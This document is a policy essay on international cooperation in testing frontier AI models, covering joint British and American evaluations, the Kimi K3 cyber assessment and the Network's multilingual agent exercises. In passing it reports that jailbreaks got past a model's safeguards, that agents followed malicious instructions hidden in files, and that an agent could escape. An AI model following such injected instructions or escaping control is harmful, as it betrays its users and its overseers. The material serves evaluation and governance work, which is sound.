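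The argument for cooperating because harm crosses borders is strongest for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and weaker for harms that depend on a country's language or institutions. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) gives cross-border harm as one of four reasons for states to act together. The others are companies moving to countries with lax rules, uneven capacity to govern AI, and the need for national systems to work together. It also says that cooperation is complex and costly, and that some AI issues don't need it.

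### A few countries host the developers

Under the testing statement, host countries would arrange the tests and share the results with the other countries. This depends heavily on the host. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before release.

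The American concern is reasonable, since a model that finds flaws in widely used software could do a lot of damage if foreign testers failed to keep the model secure. But British organisations use much of the same software and would have to wait to be warned about its flaws. The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

AISI has little power to insist on access because developers grant it voluntarily. It can offer expertise in return, and the European Union can use the size of its market to make its rules matter to foreign developers. A small country without that expertise or a large market has to rely on the goodwill of the country where the developers are based.

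Receiving the results also doesn't let a country check them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that developers and institutions in a few well-resourced countries control most of the computing, model access, data and tools that evaluators need. In joint tests by government institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute contributed tasks and translations. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators need control over their methods, what is published and whether the work continues. If exposure to the danger entitles a country to judge it independently, the statement's offer of results is not enough.

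### One test can serve many countries

Suppose a test costs 6 and is worth 4 to each of three countries. No country would pay for it alone, because that country would lose 2. If all three split the cost equally, each would pay 2 and gain 2 overall. The table shows each country's gain after costs under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
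| Nobody pays for the test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three split the cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A and B split the cost; C gets the results free | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| A values the test at 7, pays alone and shares the results | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| A values the test at 7, pays alone and keeps the results | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows why countries may fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit. C does better by letting the other two pay, and they would still go ahead because each gains 1. But every country would prefer to be in C's position, so all three may wait for the others to pay. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) describes the same problem in a mathematical model of firms that share security costs. When firms can see one another's precautions, a coalition of all of them is not always stable, because some may prefer to stay outside and still benefit.

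A and B could refuse to give C the results unless it paid. C would then gain 2 by joining and nothing by staying out. Withholding works for a confidential report, but much less well for the safety improvements that follow from it. If the developer fixes a fault that A and B found, C's citizens are safer too, even if C paid nothing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a jointly funded safety project partly because AI safety, as a public good, may otherwise be underfunded.

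If A values the test at 7, it will pay the whole cost and still gain 1. The countries no longer need an agreement to get the test done, and B and C have little reason to contribute because A would lose by cancelling it. They still need A to share the results. Sharing raises the total gain from 1 to 9 at almost no cost to A, but A can ask for payment in return. A also chooses what to test, and may neglect dangers that matter more to B and C.

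The United Kingdom resembles this country in some ways. It set up AISI without waiting for others to share the cost. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the institute is now the best-funded body of its kind.

Real tests also fit the example fairly well, because building a test can cost far more than reusing it, as with AISI's Zero Energy cyber range. Sharing the range would therefore save another institute much more than splitting the cost of a run. However, OpenAI's models solved the range the first time AISI used it, so a test can lose much of its value before other countries use it. Sharing a test with more users also makes a leak more likely.

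Countries should still duplicate some tests. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute repeats the same mistake.

### Different methods give different answers

Two institutes that give a model different token budgets may get opposite results on the same simulated attack. Both results would be correct, but a minister who read only the headlines would think the institutes disagreed about the model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a related problem from the institute's first year: testers have limited time to draw out each model's best performance, and uneven effort makes models hard to compare.

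Developers also have an interest in common methods. Thurnherr argues that if institutes agree on what they expect, companies can spend more on safety and less on meeting conflicting demands.

Results can be comparable even if the tests differ. Institutes could use different tasks and publish the token budget, tools, instructions and active safeguards for each. They could also run a small common set of tasks to see whether their methods give similar results, and keep their other tests separate. This would preserve most of the benefit of independent checks and allow tests in languages that a single shared English test would miss.

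Even agreeing on good practice takes time. An international network of government institutes founded in 2024 took until July 2026 to complete its first guide, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Being careful alone can be costly

A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues note that countries face a similar choice if they think others are not adopting comparable measures. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) adds that companies are likely to resist real constraints unless they see the rules as fair, technically justified and applied consistently to competitors.

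The fear that precautions will put a company behind its competitors is sometimes exaggerated. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, for instance, did not stop it from releasing new flagship models. The risk also depends on the precaution. Two weeks of testing is a minor delay, while a company that withholds a model for a year could lose its lead. The fear is therefore a much stronger reason for joint mitigation than for joint measurement.

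An agreement also helps only if the parties trust one another to keep it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement ended after a change of administration. A government that signs a voluntary agreement in good faith may not be able to bind its successor.

The testing statement does little to address this fear where it is strongest, because its promises don't include China. It would not reassure an American developer worried about losing ground to Chinese rivals.

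### The case for national control

Some knowledge is too dangerous to share widely. AISI notes that detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about how people could cause harm and who might try. A foreign partner in a cyber test might also learn about weaknesses in the host's power or telephone networks. These concerns apply mainly to measuring weapons and cyber capabilities. Advocates of cooperation reply that governments can share standards, software and broad conclusions without revealing the dangerous details. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also mentions early experiments with secure test environments that keep the test data private. But in these tests, where the stakes are highest, an institute that receives only a conclusion has to trust the tester.

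Commercial advantage is a separate reason for secrecy. Developers may stop cooperating with an institute that passes their secrets to competitors, especially if the law doesn't require them to cooperate. This risk applies to tests of unreleased models and any monitoring that uses company records. Thurnherr proposes deciding what to share by asking whether information contains company secrets, and whether a leak would advance capabilities or threaten national security. The table summarises the resulting advice to the British and American institutes.

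| Advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share with the network by default | Standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of incidents, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, unfinished research, forecasts, test results once a model is public |
| Withhold, or share only with trusted allies | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

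This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it would withhold pre-release results from most of the countries that need time to prepare. Publishing the results after release would be safer but much less useful.

Legal authority matters most for mitigation. The host country can order a developer on its territory to secure its model weights or stop training, which a foreign institute cannot do. But the host can use that authority and still share its findings with other countries. Countries where people use the model also have some authority. The EU, for example, can restrict a foreign company's model in its own market, and the testing statement preserves each government's responsibility to protect its citizens.

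National control can also be faster. AISI's early plans allowed one to two weeks for light tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the most thorough ones. Negotiating each test with ten other governments would add to that time. International projects can be very slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, a fusion project that includes rival powers, was nine years behind schedule. Speed matters most for tests just before release and for emergency action after an incident. Supporters of joint work can answer that governments should agree on definitions, contacts and methods beforehand, so they don't have to negotiate during an emergency.

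Distrust is hardest to overcome when rivals have to work on the same system. One side could hide a weakness in shared software, misuse access to a model, or learn testing techniques that make its own models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider joint evaluations and infrastructure more difficult than shared protocols or research on verification. Verification means checking claims, such as how much computing power a developer used, and it also has risks, because an inspector could learn about a data centre's security.

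Distrust has not always prevented cooperation. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information, and both sides benefited from fewer accidents. A method for containing dangerous AI agents might meet the same conditions, if it didn't also make the agents more capable.

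### Which task gains most

Measuring benefits most from the joint work that governments can do now. Tests are expensive to build but comparatively cheap to reuse, and one country can learn from another's results without changing its laws or accepting the same level of risk. The main exceptions are tests that involve weapons secrets or unreleased models, which governments will probably share only with close allies. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), for example, the two countries agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations. Rival countries could begin with standards and verification methods.

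Monitoring benefits less from cooperation between governments, because most of the records are private conversations held by companies, and a foreign government rarely needs to read them. It does need prompt warnings of incidents. A shared definition of an incident and a list of contacts would make those warnings easier to send, with little loss of privacy.

Joint mitigation could eventually prevent more harm than joint measurement, because one permissive country can undermine everyone else's restrictions. If developers there publish the weights of a dangerous model, other countries gain little by restricting a similar one. The best open-weight models are already only months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tasks. But effective joint mitigation would require governments to give up some of the freedom they kept at Bletchley. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to pursue a global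 agreement when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

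## What joint work has achieved

The closest cooperation so far has been between the American and British institutes. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They used partly different tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development, so each institute could compare its findings with the other's. Both institutes found that known jailbreaks usually got past Claude's built-in safeguards. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration, but already noted doubts about the future of the US institute.

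### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The two institutes worked together again to assess the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to make the model's weights available to download by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave other governments about four days to read them before that date.

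One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. If we treat the flaws as a random sample, Kimi K3's true success rate for this outcome could still be as high as about 9%.

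The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps with the same budget of 100 million tokens, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this test. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, which no model had done before April.

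The practical gap may be smaller than the gap in scores. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but in the public versions these safeguards block many such requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary criminal might get more help from it than from the stronger American models.

NIST calls the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

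Working together saved the American centre from having to build its own simulated network. It probably also made the findings more credible, since a US government report that a Chinese model trails American ones could look self-serving. But the institutes published one set of results without saying which of them ran each test, so readers can't treat the British contribution as an independent replication.

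### The Network's first two exercises

On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco. The network has concentrated on how to test AI models, and its members have completed three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Singapore, the UK and the US | One model's mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, the last in 14 languages |
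| Early 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine participants, with Singapore and the UK leading one strand each | Agents' handling of fraud, sensitive information and cyber tasks |

The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and three public question sets. NIST acknowledged that at least two of the sets were probably too easy to show differences between good models. The members chose them anyway to practise running a test together, and their experts met every week to compare notes. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that the members learned that minor differences in method can affect the results.

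*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives a reason for the second exercise: people use these models in many languages, and safety checks need to protect all of them. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Telugu. Even with detailed instructions, reviewers working in the same language sometimes disagreed about an answer. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* therefore recommends setting the grading criteria beforehand and running tests on common software.

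### The third exercise: agents in nine languages

The members applied those lessons in July 2025, in their largest exercise up to then. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight. The members kept the models' names secret.

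Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary jobs in which the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. A third group contained a risk the user had overlooked, such as a password in a list of messages to post online. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not send real money or leak real data.

Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, which removed one source of variation between countries. Other members translated the material and graded the agents' work in their languages. France and South Korea also ran variations with other models, settings or grading instructions.

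Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, and Model B passed 23%. In the second exercise, which tested conversations, the best results were around 99%. The members cautiously suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but the exercises used different models and tasks.

An agent could also have a low pass rate without being dangerous, because it could fail harmless tasks by refusing them or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The Canadian team found that Model B did eight percentage points better on sensitive information in Farsi than in English, and attributed this mainly to incompetence, because the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves, unless their safeguards improve too.

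Comparisons between languages were therefore difficult. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but not for both models or every kind of task. With 156 tasks, each model's pass rate in one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the members ran each combination only once. The finished report also gives two figures for Model A's pass rate in English, 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French one.

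Translation introduced its own errors. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's data, the agent couldn't find that person and failed. Machine translation worked badly here because translators had to decide which parts of a program a local programmer would write in English. Text mixed with code was especially tiring to check in Farsi because Farsi runs from right to left.

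The members also tested whether other models could do the grading. Their two judge models disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and were usually more lenient. In one case, the judges classified a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. A country that used such judges to save money would probably overestimate how safe its agents were, although in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the humans.

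### The third exercise: cyber tests at three sites

AISI led the cyber strand, in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 79 relatively easy challenges and 40 harder ones. The three sites first ran the same baseline tests, with ten attempts at each challenge, to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each then changed some of the conditions. Members from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

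Most of the changes mattered less than the members expected. Changing the prompts had no significant effect. When the testers took away one of the agents' two main tools, the agents usually did the same work with the other, though they used many more tokens. The choice of challenges mattered most. In one comparison, Model E solved about two thirds of the easier set but a tenth of the harder one.

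Higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success rate but hardly changed Model F's. Testing both models at the same temperature could therefore favour one of them, so the members recommend finding good settings for each model before the full test. The report's list of key findings mistakenly attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error.

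Faults in the tests caused many of the failures. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one challenge named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An agent could still solve most of the faulty challenges another way, but the published scores may understate what the models could do.

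Another lesson, about token budgets, soon became outdated. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and both models stopped improving before 1 million. Model E often ran out of tokens, but it had spent many of them repeating the same plan. By the time Seah and colleagues published the full report in January 2026, newer models could use far larger budgets. The members had anticipated this and gave advice that still holds, which was that testers should find the point of diminishing returns for a comparable model instead of copying their limit.

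The United States took no part in the second or third exercise, but the cyber strand still used American code to run the harder challenges.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

The Network began as a group of technical organisations that aimed, in the words of its mission statement, "to advance AI safety". In December 2025, it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which leaves the word "safety" out of its name.

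A generous interpretation is that the new name describes what the group was already doing. All three exercises took place under the old name and were mainly about method. The ten members are the same, and they may achieve more if they can agree on how to measure a model than if they argue about how much danger to accept.

The less generous interpretation is that governments lost interest in safety and chose a name that would not offend anyone. The UK and US institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described a shift towards rapid development in the US, though the institute's main role stayed much the same. The Network's stated purpose has also changed. The AI Security Institute now presents the Network's guidance as support for outside evaluators, who promote "trusted adoption of AI".

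The exercises support the first interpretation more than the second, because the Network had never done the work that critics might accuse it of abandoning. Its members had not jointly tested the most dangerous abilities of the strongest models or decided what result should stop a release. But the new name makes it easier to leave those tasks undone, because a member that wanted the Network to take a position on an unsafe model would now have to argue that doing so was part of measurement.

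In February 2026, the Network published a list of open questions about evaluation. At a meeting in Seoul in July, it completed its first guide to best practice. The guide covers how to choose tests that suit the question, make results comparable, get a model's best performance, and keep useful logs. It builds on NIST guidance.

Three members also published answers to some of the open questions. Singapore discussed how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and users, as well as the underlying model. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. France advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests. This advice is probably most useful to members that can't afford to build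 a cyber range. The Network plans to focus on agents next.

### Exchange between companies and a shared summary of the evidence

Companies need to warn one another too, because someone banned by one developer can move to another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A jailbreak that works on several models is one example of such a vulnerability. Under this agreement, warnings like the one Anthropic gave other laboratories in the chikungunya case should become routine.

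Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much or how quickly they share. The Forum's founders were all American companies, so its agreement does little for a developer such as Moonshot. The agreement also can't replace government testing, because companies choose what to tell competitors and have little reason to report a weakness that only they know about.

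The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest shared product of the Bletchley process. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises published research and doesn't recommend policies, which helps governments that disagree about regulation use the same evidence. A country without its own institute can use it to learn what tests have found and how reliable they are.

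An annual review is less useful for urgent decisions. The 2026 edition came out in February, before Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 or GPT-6 Astra. The review also depends largely on what developers and institutes publish, so a government that stops publishing its tests weakens the shared evidence.

### The US centre stops publishing

The American centre was a founding member of the Network and AISI's main partner, but its position became much less secure in 2026. This account draws on *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times), *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* (SC Media) and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, November).

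| Month in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days |
| May | The centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down on White House instructions |
| June | Officials asked it to stop publishing assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order |
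| July | The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months; the Kimi K3 assessment appeared |
| August | Members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing |
| November | The centre still had no permanent director, and officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office |

The halt was not complete, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. The centre also worked with Scale on the chemistry questions published in October. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that did worse than its American rivals. If the centre publishes only results like that, the public will learn about the weaknesses of foreign models but not of the American models most people use.

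One reason for more secrecy is that a report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers. Some officials also want security agencies to have more influence over testing. The Associated Press notes that a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding technical details, but it doesn't justify withholding a short conclusion like the one the centre published for Kimi K3.

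The centre continued to test models privately after the June request, and its May agreements allow tests in classified environments. It could therefore still share results with AISI, but the Network's other members and everyone outside it would have no way of knowing what the two had found.

Meanwhile, in August the US government completed its own framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack, which the June executive order had called for. Developers are invited but not required to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In September, the White House asked for American officials to test new models before AISI did. This was a step backwards from late 2024, when the two institutes had tested models side by side.

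### Openings beyond the Network

China is not a member of the Network but can be involved in other ways, such as through the incident channel that it and the United States announced in September. The channel is modest but suits rivals, because a government can warn another about an escaped agent without revealing how it tests models. Its value will depend on whether either side uses it promptly when its own developers are at fault.

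China is also building its own institutions. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Many countries in these regions do not belong to the Network. If the new organisation offers them training and access to models, they may have more reason to adopt Chinese evaluation methods than the Network's.

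The British government hopes to pursue a global agreement in 2027 at the G20, which includes the United States as well as China, India and Brazil, the three of them that did not join the 2023 statement on testing. That makes the G20 a better place than the Network to negotiate common rules, but also a harder one, because President Trump opposes worldwide regulation. An agreement on reporting incidents would require fewer concessions from him than one on limiting models, and negotiators could build on the US–China channel.

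### How this compares with the promises of 2023

In 2023, governments hoped for shared methods, results and standards, and shared methods have progressed furthest. Institutes now reuse one another's software and simulated computer networks, and an evaluator in Kenya or Canada can start from a guide that ten Network members have agreed on. The members completed that guide about 20 months after the Network's launch. In that time, the best models went from answering questions to attacking whole computer networks, so the Network will have to revise its advice much faster than it wrote it.

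Governments have shared far fewer results that others can act on. The third exercise did not name the models it tested. That was reasonable for studying methods, but a minister can't restrict or avoid a model without knowing which one it is. The Kimi K3 assessment was much more useful because it named the model and appeared before the weights were due to be released. It was also easier to publish than a test of an unreleased American model would be, because neither government had to protect a domestic company's secrets.

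Shared standards are the furthest from being achieved. The Network's guide gives advice to evaluators but sets no requirements for developers to meet. Two institutes could follow it fully, get the same score for the same model, and still disagree about whether to allow the model's release. To turn their common methods into a standard, governments would have to agree on which scores require stronger safeguards. In 2023, they left that decision to each country.
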